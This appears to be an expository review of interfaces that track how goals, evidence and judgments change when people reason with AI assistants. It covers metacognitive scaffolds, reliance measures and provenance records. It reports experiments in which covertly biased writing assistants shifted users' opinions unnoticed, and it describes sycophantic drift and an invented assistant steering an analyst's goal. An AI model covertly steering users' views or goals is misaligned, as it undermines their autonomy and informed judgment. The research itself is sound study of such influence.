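# Interfaces that show how goals, evidence and judgments change when people reason with AI

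## What these interfaces are meant to show

People now use AI systems built on large language models (LLMs, programs that generate text in reply to text) to plan projects, analyse data and weigh decisions over dozens of messages. During this work, a person's goal can change, and so can the evidence behind their conclusion and their view of what each option would lead to. Some of these changes start with the person and some with the AI, and the person may later be unable to tell which. Researchers in human-computer interaction have begun to design interfaces that show these changes so that people can judge the AI's part in them.

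Suppose an analyst at a manufacturer opens a chat to find out why the defect rate jumped in March. The assistant lists several things to check, and she chooses to compare suppliers because she already has that data. One supplier's parts look worse. The assistant offers to estimate what a switch would save, and then to draft a memo. Forty messages in, she is polishing a case for dropping the supplier, and if a colleague asked, she would say she had been working on that all afternoon. She still doesn't know why the defect rate jumped in March, since the supplier's parts may have been just as bad in February.

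The transcript contains every step of this, but she could reread much of it without noticing that her goal had changed. A chat log lists messages in the order they arrived and doesn't track goals separately. Her first question is still at the top, and she never withdrew it. She adopted the new goal gradually, by replying "yes" or "go ahead" to offers, so no single message marks the switch. To find it, she would have to suspect that it had happened, then scroll back and compare earlier messages with later ones.

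Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *OnGoal*, describe a related problem in ordinary chats. A sales analyst who narrows a broad question over several turns may struggle to tell whether the model is answering the current question or an older one. A wedding planner scrolling through a growing log loses track of which requests the model has met, which are pending and which contradict each other. Their main concern is a model that stops following the user's goals, but in the defect case the model kept up as the user changed.

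People may also misjudge how much they shaped the goal themselves. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of real task-focused conversations that attributes 11 to 26% of the "goal-shaping" contributions to the model. They take this as a sign that users overestimate their own share. The percentage suggests that AI contributions to the goal are not rare, but it alone cannot establish that users overestimate their share, because it measures what happened in the conversations and not what users believed.

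### Metacognition and scaffolds

To catch the switch, the analyst would have had to watch her own thinking as well as the suppliers. Psychologists call this attention to one's own thinking metacognition. It consists of monitoring, or assessing how one's thinking is going, and control, or adjusting it. A reader who senses that she has missed the gist of a page is monitoring, and she exercises control when she decides to reread it.

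This line of work began with *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* by Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues (2023). They trace the concept of metacognition to the developmental psychologist John Flavell, who popularised it in the late 1970s while studying how children become aware of their own thought. Nelson and Narens later distinguished the object level, where a person perceives, remembers and decides, from a meta level that monitors and directs those activities. They also showed that adults can reflect on their thoughts but often miss the premises behind their decisions.

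Tankelevitch and colleagues argue that generative AI makes heavy demands on this ability. They compare the user to a manager who has to know what she wants, break it into tasks she can delegate to her team, assess the results and adjust the plan. Someone writing to a senior colleague adopts the right tone without putting it into words, but an LLM often needs to be told what tone to use, so the user has to state a goal that could have stayed tacit. If the output is poor, she must work out whether the cause is the prompt, the settings, the model's limits or chance, since the same prompt can produce different results. She also has to keep her goal in mind as the output changes. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite an earlier user study in which unexpected output derailed some participants from their task, which is close to what happened to the analyst.

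To judge the output, people need a different kind of self-knowledge, an accurate sense of their own ability to judge it. Text that an LLM produces quickly and fluently might inflate their confidence, much as people in one cited experiment rated answers as more correct simply because the answers appeared sooner after the problem. More confident people tend to put less effort into checking. People also have to decide whether to use the AI for a given task at all, which requires a fair estimate of how well they would do without it.

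Much of this was inference at the time. The paper draws on psychological findings and early user studies, and reports no experiment of its own. The studies it cites on how self-confidence affects reliance on AI output mostly involved AI that gives advice or classifies, such as a chess aid, and it notes that equivalent work with generative AI was missing. Its assumption that users' goals can change during the interaction, and that a system can and should help people clarify them, matters a good deal for the analyst.

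The paper offers two kinds of remedy. Designers can reduce the demand on people's metacognition by making the AI easier to understand and its settings easier to handle, or they can support metacognition directly. They can provide this support through a metacognitive scaffold, a part of the interface that prompts or helps people to monitor and adjust their own thinking. A scaffold may be temporary. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study in which metacognitive prompts helped students most when the prompts faded out gradually as the students took over the habit.

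Kewenig and colleagues built an interface that generates controls specific to each writing request. Users specify what the text should achieve and how to break the task into parts before the AI writes a draft. In an experiment with 297 knowledge workers, people who had these controls wrote better briefs but rated the AI as less helpful than those without them.

### The *Rationalize* proposal

Those controls mainly help before the first draft, but the analyst's trouble began later, after she had stated a clear goal. *Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026), a short paper for a workshop on bidirectional alignment at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, is about what happens as the work proceeds.

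*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) defines bidirectional alignment as a combination of two processes. One fits AI to people by building human goals and values into how it is trained and steered. The other helps people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. The workshop proposal, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), describes bidirectional alignment as a continuous process of mutual adaptation, in contrast to the older view that only the AI has to change.

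Dasgupta and colleagues assume that two parties cannot align their reasoning if neither can see the other's. They want both the person and the AI to state the parts of their reasoning in what they call a shared semantic reasoning space, and they take the list of parts from Richard Paul and Linda Elder's framework for teaching critical thinking. The University of Louisville's *Paul-Elder Critical Thinking Framework* explains the eight "elements of thought" in plain sentences, including that all reasoning has a purpose, rests on assumptions and leads somewhere. *Rationalize* adds an AI counterpart to each element. Its own example of a human purpose is understanding a spike in defect rates, and the middle column below fills in the other elements for the imaginary analyst.

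| Element of thought | The analyst | Counterpart in the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Bring the defect rate back down | Objectives and constraints |
| Question | Why did the rate jump in March? | The prompt or task |
| Information | Inspection logs, supplier records | Training data and retrieved data |
| Concepts | What counts as a defect | Learned representations |
| Assumptions | Inspectors applied the same standard all year | Inductive biases (built-in leanings in how a model generalises from data) |
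| Inferences | One supplier's parts fail more often | Inference procedures |
| Implications | A switch would cut defects and end a contract | Implicit trade-offs |
| Point of view | The plant's, not the supplier's | Implicit trade-offs |

The right-hand column is less exact than it looks. An analyst can write down her assumptions if someone asks, but a model's inductive biases are properties of its design and training, and its answer when a user asks about its assumptions may have little to do with them. Dasgupta and colleagues describe building models that expose their actual reasoning, rather than rationalise afterwards, as a central technical challenge. An interface that tracks the conversation is more dependable because the person's stated goals, the sources either side brought in and the conclusions in the text are all observable without access to the model's internals.

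Paul and Elder pair the elements with standards, including accuracy, relevance and logic, for judging how well a person uses each one. *Rationalize* adopts the elements without those standards. A display built on the elements alone could therefore show that the analyst's question had changed, but not whether the change was an improvement.

*Rationalize* pairs human and AI roles because not every element matters equally at every moment. In *Beyond Visual Analytics*, Wenskovitch, Fallon and colleagues had already described four roles for a person analysing data with a machine: Explorer, Investigator, Teacher and Judge. They expected the person to lose some control in this arrangement, and warned that people who feel less in charge may also monitor less well. *Rationalize*, which shares an author, Dasgupta, with the earlier paper, gives each human role a named AI partner.

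While the problem is still vague, the person acts as an Explorer and the AI as a Guide that proposes directions. The elements involved are purpose, question and point of view. The analyst was at this stage when she took up the assistant's list of things to check. Dasgupta and colleagues warn that the Explorer may want several things at once, such as novelty, insight and lower risk, while the Guide works with something narrower, such as predicted relevance. If the interface never shows how the Guide interpreted the purpose, the narrower version can replace the Explorer's without anyone choosing it.

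Once the person starts asking specific questions, such as "Which supplier's parts fail most often?", they act as an Investigator and the AI acts as an Informant that gathers evidence and reports what it found and how sure it is. The focus is then on information, inferences and implications.

The Teacher and Student pair concerns concepts, assumptions and information. The person corrects the AI, for instance by telling it that cosmetic scratches do not count as defects, and needs to see whether the AI has adopted the correction. The roles can also reverse, with the AI as tutor. The paper's matrix of roles against elements has no column for concepts, though the text treats them as central to teaching.

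In the last pair, the person is a Judge who weighs whether to act, and the AI is an Advocate that lays out evidence, trade-offs and alternatives. Implications, assumptions and points of view matter most here. Unlike an advocate in court, who argues one side, Dasgupta and colleagues' Advocate informs the decision and leaves it to the person. The analyst's assistant did not keep to this role when it offered to draft the memo. People move back and forth between the pairs within one session, as the analyst did, rather than following a fixed order. They can easily start judging a supplier before they have settled the question that led them to investigate it.

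In one paragraph of the paper, Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that an interface could show people how their goals, interpretations and judgments shift as they work. An Explorer might see how her goals have changed since the start, and an Investigator how the evidence behind the Informant's answers has changed. A Judge working with an Advocate might see how their view of the consequences grew sharper as they deliberated. The researchers hope that seeing these changes will lead people to think about how they have been reasoning and recognise when the AI's influence was "useful, misleading, or excessive", though they do not define those three words. They also discuss related ideas, including feedback on a single element of the reasoning and possible measures of alignment for each role pair.

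*Rationalize* is a conceptual paper. Dasgupta and colleagues built no system and ran no experiment, and they say the framework is not a finished solution. The existing tools they mention illustrate the role pairs but do not test the claim about noticing influence. For that claim to hold, the analyst would have to look at the display, understand that her goal had changed, connect the change to the assistant's offers, and then decide whether she minded. A display could get her through the first two steps without getting her through the others.

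### Explanation, reflection and change

This proposal is easily confused with two more familiar kinds of help, but evidence for one does not apply to the others.

An explanation of an AI's answer shows where the answer came from. Tankelevitch and colleagues discuss explanations that link parts of an output to parts of the prompt, or that mark where the model is uncertain. For the analyst's memo, an explanation might list the supplier records, the cost figures and the model's uncertainty about the projected saving. Even if every item were accurate and she learned more about the memo, she would still not realise that she had set out to write something else.

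A prompt to reflect is a question such as "What are you trying to achieve?", "How sure are you?" or "What have you left out?" This is the usual form of scaffold, and it can help a lot at the start of a task. It has a weakness late in a conversation, because the person answers from her present understanding. If the analyst were asked for her goal at message forty, she would sincerely reply that she wants to make the case for a new supplier.

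A display of how the joint reasoning has changed gives her something to compare that answer with. It might show her opening question beside her current one and mark the messages where the assistant first raised switching suppliers and where she agreed. It would not show how the model arrived at its cost estimate or whether changing the question was a mistake. Replacing a bad supplier may be worth more to the plant than explaining one bad month, but with the display she would know she was making that choice.

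One interface can combine these kinds of help. OnGoal, for instance, explains how a reply addresses a goal and also shows progress on goals over time. When judging a design, though, it matters which part a study tested. The experiment by Kewenig and colleagues gives good reason to ask people for their goals before the AI starts writing, but it did not test whether people notice later in a long conversation that those goals have changed.

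## Useful, misleading and excessive influence, and how well people notice it

Dasgupta and colleagues hope that a display of changes will help people recognise useful, misleading or excessive influence, but a designer cannot check whether it works without knowing what those terms mean.

An AI's influence is useful when the change it prompts brings a person closer to the truth or to a goal they endorse on reflection, and misleading when the change takes them further from either. Influence is excessive when the change is larger than the reasons for it support, or when the person adopts it without examining it. Excess depends on how the person reached a conclusion, not on whether the conclusion is right, so someone can be right and still have deferred too much.

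Suppose the assistant tells the analyst that one supplier's parts caused most of the March defects.

| | She checks the claim and moves as far as the reasons support | She accepts the claim without checking |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | Useful | Useful and excessive |
| The claim is false | Misleading | Misleading and excessive |

If she accepts a true claim without checking it, nothing goes wrong this month, but she would have accepted a false claim just as readily, and she could not defend her conclusion to a colleague who asked about it. She can also check a claim carefully and still be wrong, for example if the inspection log assigns a bad batch to the wrong supplier and the assistant's claim matches the log.

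An interface usually cannot determine whether the supplier is to blame. It can track which reasons the assistant gave and whether the analyst opened the records behind them, so it is better placed to reveal excessive influence than misleading influence. The analyst needs the skill that Forshaw, in *The Metacognition Paradox*, describes as noticing when one is deferring rather than deciding. This skill is part of what Forshaw calls double metacognition, monitoring the AI's reasoning as well as one's own. Forshaw proposes the idea as a guide for designers and has not tested it.

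Most experiments on AI advice use different terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. By these definitions, the analyst who accepts a true claim without reading it has not over-relied on the AI, although its influence on her was excessive.

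### Measuring influence when there is a right answer

Psychologists who study how people take advice often calculate the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the adviser's estimate that a person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Say the analyst first estimates that 50% of the defective parts came from the supplier. The assistant's estimate is 90%, and she settles on 80%. She has moved 30 of a possible 40 points, so the weight of advice is 0.75. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it outright.

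The weight is 0.75 whether the move made her estimate more or less accurate. If the true share is 85%, her error shrank from 35 points to 5, but if it is 60%, her error grew from 10 points to 20.

There is also no single weight above which influence becomes excessive. If her estimate and the assistant's are both unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight on the assistant's estimate that minimises the expected squared error is the variance of her errors divided by the sum of the two variances. That weight is 0.5 when the two estimates are equally reliable and 0.75 when the variance of her errors is three times that of the assistant's. She will rarely know these variances, and the errors may not be independent, for instance if she and the assistant both worked from the same faulty log.

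The calculation also requires an estimate made before the advice arrived, and it is undefined if the advice matches that estimate, because the denominator is then zero. It cannot distinguish a change she made because the assistant sounded sure from one she made after rereading the records.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes in full two measures that Schemmer and colleagues devised for choices between a right and a wrong answer. The person answers, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Relative AI reliance is the proportion of times the person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is the proportion of times the person keeps the right answer when their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong.

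For example, an inspector sorts 100 parts into sound and defective with an AI's help. On 40 parts, she is wrong at first and the AI is right. She switches to the AI's answer on 28 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 28/40, or 0.70. On another 20 parts, she is right at first and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer on 9 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 9/20, or 0.45. She and the AI agree from the start on the remaining 40 parts.

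Across the 60 disagreements, the inspector ends up right on 37 parts. She would have been right on 20 if she had worked alone, and on 40 if she had copied the AI's answer every time. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if it leads the person and the AI to perform better together than either would alone. The inspector falls short of this standard because she abandons her correct answers too often.

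Simpler measures would hide the problem. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. The inspector's switch fraction is 39/60, or 0.65, which combines 28 good switches with 11 bad ones. The agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, is even harder to interpret because, as *Explain To Decide* points out, a person may match correct advice because they judged it well or because they would have given the same answer anyway.

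Because of that ambiguity, Schemmer and colleagues' measures cover only initial disagreements, so they miss the harm an assistant can do by agreeing. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares how three schemes classify each combination of first answer, advice and final answer. When the person and the AI are both wrong and the person stays wrong, the older scheme counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' scheme has no category for it. For example, if the analyst already suspects the supplier and the assistant agrees, she may stop looking for other causes even though her answer hasn't changed.

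Neither measure captures what the AI did before the person formed a view. The analyst chose to compare suppliers from a list that the assistant had written, so the assistant had already helped to shape her first answer before anyone could record it.

### When the thing that changed is a goal

A new goal can't be checked against a correct answer. The closest substitute is to show the person where the goal came from and what it replaced, then ask whether they want to keep it.

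It matters whether the analyst is shown how she started before she judges the supplier memo. At message forty, she would endorse the memo if nobody reminded her. After seeing the history, she might say the plant needs a cheaper supplier anyway, in which case the influence was useful. If she says she had forgotten about March, the assistant has led her away from a goal she still holds.

Endorsement is weaker evidence than an answer key because the influence may have shaped the judgment used to assess it. People whose preferences have shifted tend to approve of the shift. A designer can make the test harder to pass by asking the analyst at the start what would justify a change of goal, or by asking her again the next day whether she endorses the change. In an experiment, researchers can also compare her choices with those of people who did the same work without the assistant's suggestions.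 If many more people recommend a new supplier when an assistant keeps bringing it up, the suggestions have had an effect, even if all of those people endorse the result.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

That kind of comparison has produced the clearest evidence that AI can change people's views without their noticing. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. Everyone else had an assistant built on the language model GPT-3, which suggested how to continue the text whenever they paused. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue in one group that social media is good for society and in the other that it is bad.

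People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. Their opinions also moved towards the assistant's view. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shifts were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

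Haste explains part of the effect on the posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. Accepting suggestions without much thought is one form of excessive influence, but the assistant also influenced the slower writers. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, so they did not simply let the assistant write for them.

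The researchers waited until after the task to ask people what they had believed before it, because stating a view beforehand might have committed participants to it. These answers also leaned towards the assistant's side, by 14% of a standard deviation. People's memory of their original opinion seems to have shifted along with the opinion itself. An interface that asks the analyst at the end of the afternoon what she originally thought could have the same problem.

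Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased or that it influenced them, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), an account of the research for a general audience.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received pro-testing suggestions from GPT-3.5 as they wrote, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without its help. Those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. They also moved further towards it than those who read the list.

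The list makes it possible to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of how they reached people. People who read the list also saw reasons to favour testing, so those reasons alone can't easily explain the larger shift among people who wrote with the assistant. This comparison is close to a direct measure of excessive influence, although people may have skimmed the list and paid more attention to suggestions that appeared in their own sentences.

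About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their attitudes also shifted. A display that measures AI influence by marking the text the AI wrote would mark nothing in these people's essays, so they could reasonably conclude that the assistant had made no difference.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, dealt with the weakness in the 2023 design by recording participants' opinions weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant, this time based on GPT-4, moved from their earlier positions in the direction of its bias, while the control group did not. Most people who saw biased suggestions described the assistant as reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that it had influenced their thinking.

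The average shift shows that people who denied being influenced underestimated the effect as a group, though some of them may not have changed their views. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The article's concern is that a small push could change a population's position on a policy if many people use the same biased model.

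Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that people would resist the bias if they knew about it. They warned some participants before the task and told others right after it, but neither reduced the shift. This gives serious reason to doubt that people will correct for AI influence once an interface reveals it. It also complicates the endorsement test, because the people who learned of the bias afterwards kept their new opinions. Their answers don't show whether they thought the matter over and agreed with the assistant or were unable to undo its effect on them.

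However, the warnings told people only that the assistant was biased, not which of their own ideas had come from it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team wonders whether people need help at the moment a biased suggestion appears. That might depend on why attitudes shift, which the experiments did not establish. If people infer their opinions from what they have written, it might help to show them which arguments the AI introduced. If the suggestions work by bringing one side's arguments to mind more easily, people may also need to see the other side's arguments. *Reactive Writers* (2026) also notes that earlier studies showed that biased suggestions affect what people write, but did not show in detail how new ideas enter the writing.

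Warnings have worked better on a task with right answers. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples by their mix of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations on one kind of sample. In the first phase, people who knew about the risk of error misclassified 32% of those samples, compared with 35% for people who did not. In the second phase, the rates were 15% and 24%, compared with 6% for people who had worked without the AI. The warning reduced the bias people carried into the second phase but did not remove it. It may have helped here because people can recount dark cells, whereas they have no similar way to check an opinion about the death penalty.

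### Better results, poorer self-assessment

People can also misjudge how well they did with an AI, even when they know they used one. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had ChatGPT open beside the problems and had to send it at least one prompt for each. On average, they got 12.98 right but believed they had got 16.50 right. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who worked on the same problems without AI averaged 9.45.

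Confidence in individual answers was not a much better guide to whether they were correct. For each person, Fernandes and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.62. People were 82% confident in their correct answers and 77% confident in their incorrect ones, so their confidence would have been little help in deciding which answers to recheck.

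Much of the error may have come from overestimating the AI. Participants guessed that ChatGPT would have solved 17.74 problems alone, but it averaged 13.65. On average, they did slightly worse than the system they were supposed to supervise. People with more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate their own scores more, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

The first experiment compared new participants with people from an older study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Fernandes and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 452 people and their own group without AI. They offered money for accurate self-assessment and found the same pattern. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question, which suggests that many accepted its first answer with little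 questioning.

People who use AI are not always overconfident, so designers should not assume that they will be. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared predicted and actual scores on a six-question final test for 704 people in five groups, one of which had no AI. All five groups did better than they had predicted. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 questions and the group with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. These findings do not contradict the ChatGPT study, because predicting a test score is a different judgment from estimating how many answers were right after working through problems with ChatGPT.

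Even an accurate score would not have told participants how far ChatGPT had influenced them. Someone might judge the quality of their work well but miss how the AI changed it, or know which answers they copied but misjudge how many were correct. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) discusses research in which people often did not realise that essays written with AI were becoming more alike. Each essay could be good by itself, and a writer who sees only their own has no reason to ask whether other users of the same tool are producing much the same thing. Mikeda suggests that interfaces could show how a piece of work compares with the AI's typical output, but has not tested this.

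### How influence builds up over a long exchange

These experiments lasted for a single task, but the analyst's goal changed over forty messages, and people may return to the same assistant for months. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes an account of what happens over these longer periods. It calls the relationship entangled because the person and the AI keep adapting to each other.

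People tend to ask questions that reflect what they already believe. They leave some of the searching and comparing to the AI and tend to trust its replies. The AI in turn tends to agree with them and fits its answers to their stated or implied preferences. Each exchange therefore makes this pattern easier to repeat. The user keeps returning to some possibilities, stops considering others, and can become more confident without learning anything new.

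Lopez-Lopez and colleagues describe three things that this process can shape. The first is how people frame their questions. The analyst asked why defects rose, then which supplier was worst, and then how much a switch would save, each time taking the previous answer for granted. The second is how people interpret evidence, including what seems plausible and what seems to need checking. At the start of the afternoon, a supplier's high failure rate in March might have led her to check the February figures, but by the time she was writing the memo, it looked like confirmation. The third is when people feel ready to act. A fluent, well-organised memo can make the matter seem settled even if the evidence is no better than it was an hour earlier.

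They use "drift" to mean a gradual, often unnoticed shift from a starting point towards a state that the person would not normally have reached alone. Drift can be cognitive, affecting beliefs, confidence and interpretation, or behavioural, affecting what people do, such as how often they verify an answer or what they delegate. For example, a person might begin by using an AI to explore political arguments and later start sharing its claims in public without checking them.

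Drift is not always bad in this account, since people also learn through repeated conversation. It can also happen without false information. An assistant could give the analyst accurate supplier figures all afternoon and still narrow her inquiry, because she never asked about anything else. A tool that only checked the assistant's answers for errors would miss this narrowing.

The framework identifies four moments when people could intervene, with a cue and a response for each. Before they start, they can decide whether the AI will be a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner. During the exchange, they can ask for the strongest counterargument if they notice that they feel very confident or that a reply seems unusually smooth. Over days or weeks, they can pause or look for alternatives if they notice that they keep rephrasing the same question. Before acting, they can check independently,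 and more thoroughly when the stakes are higher.

Each of these routines depends on the person noticing the cue, and the experiments on writing assistants suggest that people often won't. Software may detect some cues more easily than people do. An interface could register that the analyst had asked four versions of the same question, or that she was about to send a memo without opening the February records.

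Lopez-Lopez and colleagues present all this as a framework with conjectures to test, and report no experiment of their own. They draw on research into confirmation bias, AI systems that agree too readily, and feedback between people and biased AI. To measure drift, they recommend following the same people over time and recording how they search, stop, verify and act, as well as what they believe. Without such records, it is unclear how often ordinary long conversations change people's reasoning in this way, or by how much.

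### When people notice influence, or resist too much of it

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people judged whether arrays of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched only 32.72% of the time, but their own judgments still became more biased after they had worked with it.

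Some people also recognise that an AI has contributed to their work. Mikeda cites a study of idea generation in which people claimed 48% of the responsibility for ideas they had produced with ChatGPT, compared with 64% in the control group. Whether or not these estimates are accurate, the ChatGPT users did not regard the ideas as entirely their own.

Once people become suspicious, they may reject advice that would have helped them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people who held a misconception about economics to adopt the consensus view of academic economists. The researchers instructed it not to invent evidence or deceive anyone. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased, so their suspicion helped preserve the misconception.

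People can judge an AI's reliability accurately and still use that knowledge badly. Participants in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* expected an automated fact checker to be right about 70% of the time, close to experts' estimates at the time. That left them enough doubt to dismiss corrections they disliked. How much they endorsed the misinformation afterwards depended strongly on their prior views on the issue.

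A display that makes people warier of AI in general could therefore make their decisions less accurate. Suppose a display made the inspector more suspicious, so that she kept 14 of her 20 correct answers instead of 9. Her relative self-reliance would rise from 0.45 to 0.70. But if her suspicion also led her to accept only 16 of the 40 corrections she needed, instead of 28, she would be right on 30 of the 60 disputed parts, down from 37. Researchers who measured only how often she resisted bad advice would conclude that the display had helped.

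## Recording the reasoning so that changes can be found and trusted

An interface can show that a goal changed only if the software has kept the earlier goal in a form it can find. A chat log does not keep goals in such a form. A reasoning record stores goals, evidence and judgments as separate entries, each with its own history.

A shorter invented case, nine turns long, shows what such a record contains. At turn 1, a factory analyst asks an AI assistant why the defect rate rose from 2% to 5%. At turn 3, the assistant suggests working out whether to drop supplier B, and she replies "go ahead". The goal has changed from finding the cause to deciding whether to replace supplier B. She adds an inspection log at turn 4, and the assistant adds a summary of the same log at turn 5. At turn 6, they list the losses that keeping supplier B would cause. At turn 8, she learns that the log is mislabelled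 and that some of the bad parts listed under supplier B came from elsewhere. At turn 9, her manager joins and adds harm to customers to the list of losses.

| Entry | Turn | Content | Proposed by | Accepted by | Reason given | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, v1 | 1 | Find out why defects rose from 2% to 5% | Analyst | Analyst | The rate more than doubled | – |
| Goal 1, v2 | 3 | Decide whether to replace supplier B | AI | Analyst ("go ahead") | None | – |
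| Evidence 1, v1 | 4 | Inspection log: most bad parts came from B | Analyst | Analyst | It covers the right months | – |
| Evidence 2, v1 | 5 | Summary: B has the highest failure rate | AI | No reply | None | Evidence 1, v1 |
| Judgment 1, v1 | 6 | Keeping B means paying for scrap and rework | AI | Analyst | "Fits the log" | Evidence 1, v1; Evidence 2, v1 |
| Evidence 1, v2 | 8 | Log withdrawn: supplier labels are wrong | Analyst | Analyst | The warehouse found the error | – |
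| Judgment 1, v2 | 9 | Keeping B also risks harm to customers | Manager | Analyst | Bad parts reach customers | Evidence 1, v1; Evidence 2, v1 |

A real record would also include the clock time and a link to the exact words in the chat. Each entry keeps its identifier when its content changes, so the software can treat the goal at turn 3 as a later version of the goal at turn 1. The last column points to a particular version of the evidence, so the software can detect that the judgment at turn 9 still relies on a log the analyst withdrew at turn 8. Working out how much of the judgment is still supported takes a further calculation.

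### What goes wrong when a field is missing

Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, audited a notebook in which researchers and AI agents at a materials laboratory record their work. The notebook stored each raw data file under the sample it came from but had no field to link a number to the file behind it. In six studies that people had recorded by hand, 13 of the 26 stored numbers matched what the software read from an attached file, 4 differed and 9 had no counterpart. One hardness value was 14.1 gigapascals in the notebook but 8.97 when the software reread the file. The database alone was not enough to tell whether someone had modified the file, revised the software or measured a different spot.

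One entry also held two competing analyses of a measurement and did not mark which one the researchers had accepted. One of the analyses was labelled with a different sample's code. The notebook's log dated every change but did not keep the numbers that people overwrote, so a reader could see that a value had changed but not what it had been.

The AI agents left a different gap. They named the source file for every result they reported, but in free text, and left the table of results empty, so a person could read the references but the software couldn't follow them. Penkov and Shen then rebuilt the notebook to store every number with its source and the version of the software that extracted it. In two trial studies recorded by agents, Penkov and Shen could trace all the stored values. These results come from one laboratory and were reported by people who built the notebook, but it is easy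 to imagine the same gaps in the analyst's record.

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose two further fields in a record for agents that diagnose computer faults without supervision. When an agent changes its plan, the new version identifies the plan it replaces and the step that triggered the change. In their example, an agent investigating failed database connections finds that one machine has stopped accepting them, so it replaces a general checklist with a plan to examine that machine. The record also keeps the explanations the agent rejected and the step that ruled each one out.

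In the factory case, the assistant may have offered options at turn 3 that the analyst rejected, such as checking whether a machine had drifted out of adjustment. If the record kept only the option she accepted, she could not see later what she had passed over. Bousmah (2026) points out in *LLMography* that W3C PROV, a widely used general standard for describing how things were produced, covers entities, activities and agents but does not specify how to represent accepted suggestions or rejected alternatives.

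### Older attempts to record reasoning

Designers have kept records like this since the 1970s. Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel devised IBIS (issue-based information system), a notation that breaks a planning discussion into issues, positions that answer them, and arguments for or against each position. In the factory case, the issue would be whether to replace supplier B, "yes" would be one position, and the log would be an argument for that position. Software designers later used similar notations to record design rationale, the reasons behind a design decision. Someone had to write all of this down, usually while also trying to solve the problem.

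Researchers in visual analytics, the study of interactive charts as tools for reasoning, tried to avoid that work by tracking analytic provenance, the history of how someone reached a finding. According to *ProvThreads* (2018), analysts do not want to interrupt their thinking to annotate it, so the system summarises an analysis from logs of their actions in the software. VisTrails, an earlier open-source system described in *ProvenanceWidgets* (2024), captures the history of both a visualisation and the data behind it.

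*A Graphical Workflow Exploration Environment For Visual Analytics* (2022) cites work that recovered analysts' strategies from these logs. But a log of clicks would show only that the analyst had filtered the data to supplier B, not whether she was still looking for the cause. People state more of their purposes in a chat, which gives a language model something to extract.

### Three ways to fill the record

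The analyst could write the entries herself. This takes the most effort, and she might skip it when she is busiest, which may also be when her goal is changing. People also make typing mistakes, such as the coating thickness of 319.4 metres recorded in Penkov and Shen's notebook.

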